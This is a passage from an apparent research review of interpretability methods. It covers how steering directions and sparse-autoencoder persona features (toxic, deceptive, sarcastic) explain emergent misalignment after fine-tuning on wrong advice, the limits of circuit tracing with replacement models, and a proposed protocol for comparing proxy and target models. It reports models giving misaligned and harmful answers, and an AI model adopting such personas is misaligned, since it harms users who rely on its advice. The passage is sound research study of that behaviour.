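In the same year, Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in a much smaller model. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted the model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Steering with the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same direction in independently trained fine-tunes.

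One direction in the smaller model and ten features in GPT-4o may seem to conflict, but the methods alone could produce this difference. If $d_j$ is the direction of SAE feature $j$ and $z_j$ its strength, the difference between the two averages is

$$\mu_{\text{misaligned}}-\mu_{\text{aligned}}\approx\sum_j\left(\bar z_j^{\text{misaligned}}-\bar z_j^{\text{aligned}}\right)d_j.$$

Subtracting averages always gives a single direction, even if ten features changed. So the smaller model could also have several persona features, and GPT-4o could have a single direction that combines its ten.

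*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

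Both groups searched for features that changed with fine-tuning and then tested their effects. A search through many thousands of features might find a few that control misalignment in almost any model, so finding some in each model is weak evidence that the models have similar internals. The kinds of feature they found are better evidence, because sarcasm appears in both GPT-4o and the open models, and few people would have guessed that it would matter.

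However, sarcasm may come from the training data as much as from the model. Wang and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-4o on obviously wrong advice, which was often cartoonish, and others on subtly wrong advice. The obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm, and the subtle ones a feature for understatement. Two groups of researchers who use similar data may therefore find similar features for that reason alone. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to fine-tune both models on the same examples, then repeat this with different examples.

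This evidence does not show that the toxic persona has the same geometry or the same place in a circuit in each model. Only the labels match, and a label like "toxic persona" could fit features that behave differently. Syed's attempt to transfer directions for this behaviour between open models was not encouraging either. Studying the proxy would have led to the correct conclusion that GPT-4o has steerable features for misaligned characters, but it would not have supplied a direction to use in GPT-4o.

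### Using a base model's features on a chat model

Wang and colleagues took an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions. They cite Lieberum and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on a base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned one. In GPT-4o, steering with the transferred features had the expected effects, which is stronger evidence of transfer than good reconstruction alone.

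The method can still miss concepts that appear only in later training, because the base model's SAE has no features for them. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations. The vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the base model's sarcasm direction and is orthogonal to every other feature. The SAE could record up to 0.6 units of extra sarcasm and leave a remainder of length 0.8 in its reconstruction error. A researcher reading the features would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more sarcastic, when most of the change was something else. Comparing the SAE's error before and after fine-tuning can reveal such a change, but not what it means.

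An SAE built from the base model could hardly have found anything but features that model already had, so its results are weak evidence that emergent misalignment strengthens personas learned in pre-training. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature gives better evidence, because it made the model misaligned without any bad training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the claim more directly in other models, by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

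Wang and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the representations probably changed little. For longer training, they suggest crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models at once. They also cite Minder and colleagues, who found problems with crosscoders, proposed fixes and used them to identify features specific to chat models.

Chat training can also change the behaviour that researchers want to explain. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it replied that it could find no such athlete. Ameisen and colleagues report a circuit in which "can't answer" features are active unless features for a known person or a known answer suppress them. A base model that guesses a sport would therefore be a poor proxy for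 studying how the chat model handles unknown names.

A proxy that matches its target under one kind of training may not match it under another, even when both are chat-trained versions of the same model. OpenAI's "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which did not learn to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on wrong advice. But it gave some harmful answers even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless data written by people increased the rate of harmful answers up to threefold. The same kind of data had almost no such effect on the ordinary version as long as its answers remained coherent.

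### How circuit tracing uses a replacement model

The circuits for Haiku come from a simplified copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues call it a replacement model, because it replaces the feedforward layers (the small networks that transform the information at each token) with a cross-layer transcoder. If $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, the transcoder's features there are

$$a^{(l)}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}x^{(l)}\right),$$

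where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the feedforward layer's output adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{(l)}=\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{(k\to l)}a^{(k)}.$$

Training makes $\hat y^{(l)}$ close to the real output while penalising the number and strength of active features.

The copy is far from exact. With 30 million features, its average error on Haiku's feedforward outputs was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, where the error was 11.5% with 10 million features. When they ran the small model's replacement on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. (They had excluded easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.)

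A local replacement model, built to explain a particular prompt, keeps the original model's attention patterns and adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so its output exactly matches the original's. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right. That depends on how much of the output comes from the features rather than from the added errors, which have no explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important inputs to each step that comes from features or the prompt rather than from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt. If a path has three steps and each is 80% complete, one can trace only $0.8^3\approx51\%$ of the influence back to the prompt.

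Path length therefore strongly affects the replacement score. On one prompt for the small model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. This is a rough calculation that combines figures from two prompts, but it suggests that most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from its shorter paths.

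A shorter path may not be the model's real one. Suppose layer 1 represents "Copenhagen" and layer 2 uses this to produce "Denmark". A cross-layer feature for "Copenhagen" in layer 1 can write "Denmark" directly into its estimate of layer 2's output. The estimated activations will be right, but the circuit will show one step where the model has two. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one strong feature often incurs a smaller penalty than two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit, and gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues observed something similar when a cross-layer transcoder reduced a path of seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer.

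Interventions on the original model provide a check, though some are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence predicted from the circuit. They also made the same change in the small model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the difference grew over further layers. Because of how the intervention works, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear in such tests, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as an answer of 98 instead of 95.

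A copy can also fail on unusual inputs, because low error on the training data does not guarantee that it computes the same function elsewhere. Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled capital letters, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why, because almost everything the method found at the scrambled words was unexplained error. The method also takes attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question, the circuit showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

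### One method applied to both models

Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. To find out whether a proxy and a target differ, researchers need to apply the same method to both on the same inputs. For addition, the closest thing to such a test is Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of Haiku with the small research model. They trained cross-layer transcoders on both and found similar families of addition features, though those in the small model were less precise. The small model was also slightly less accurate, at 98.6% against Haiku's 100%.

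This is good evidence that a small model can be a useful proxy for the general strategy. It is weaker evidence about proxies built by a different developer from the target's, because Anthropic built both models. The transcoders also differed in size and training data, and Ameisen and colleagues compared the features side by side without measuring how similar they were. Chlenski and colleagues computed attributions for two unrelated models, GPT-4o and Qwen, using the same method and prompts, but these attributions describe the effects of the input, not the steps inside the models.

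A stricter test of addition could go as follows:

1. Select sums that both models answer correctly in the same prompt format.
2. Train the same kind of transcoder on each model, with the same data and a similar level of error. Do this twice per model with different random seeds.
3. Write down predictions from the proxy before looking at the target. For example, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 should change the last digit of the answer but not the tens digit.
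4. Make the same interventions in both models, at strengths that disturb each model's activations by a similar proportion, and repeat them with random features.
5. Compare the agreement between the two models with the agreement between two runs on the same model.

The last step matters because SAEs trained on the same model can differ considerably from seed to seed. If two runs on the proxy agree on about 60% of features, and the proxy and target agree on about 55%, most of the disagreement comes from the method. If the proxy and target agree on only 20%, the models probably do differ. Writing the predictions first would also avoid the problem that the researchers who labelled Haiku's features already knew the results from open models.

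The same design would suit emergent misalignment. Researchers would fine-tune both models on the same bad advice and ask them the same test questions. For a closed model, only the developer or outside researchers with access from the developer could run either test.
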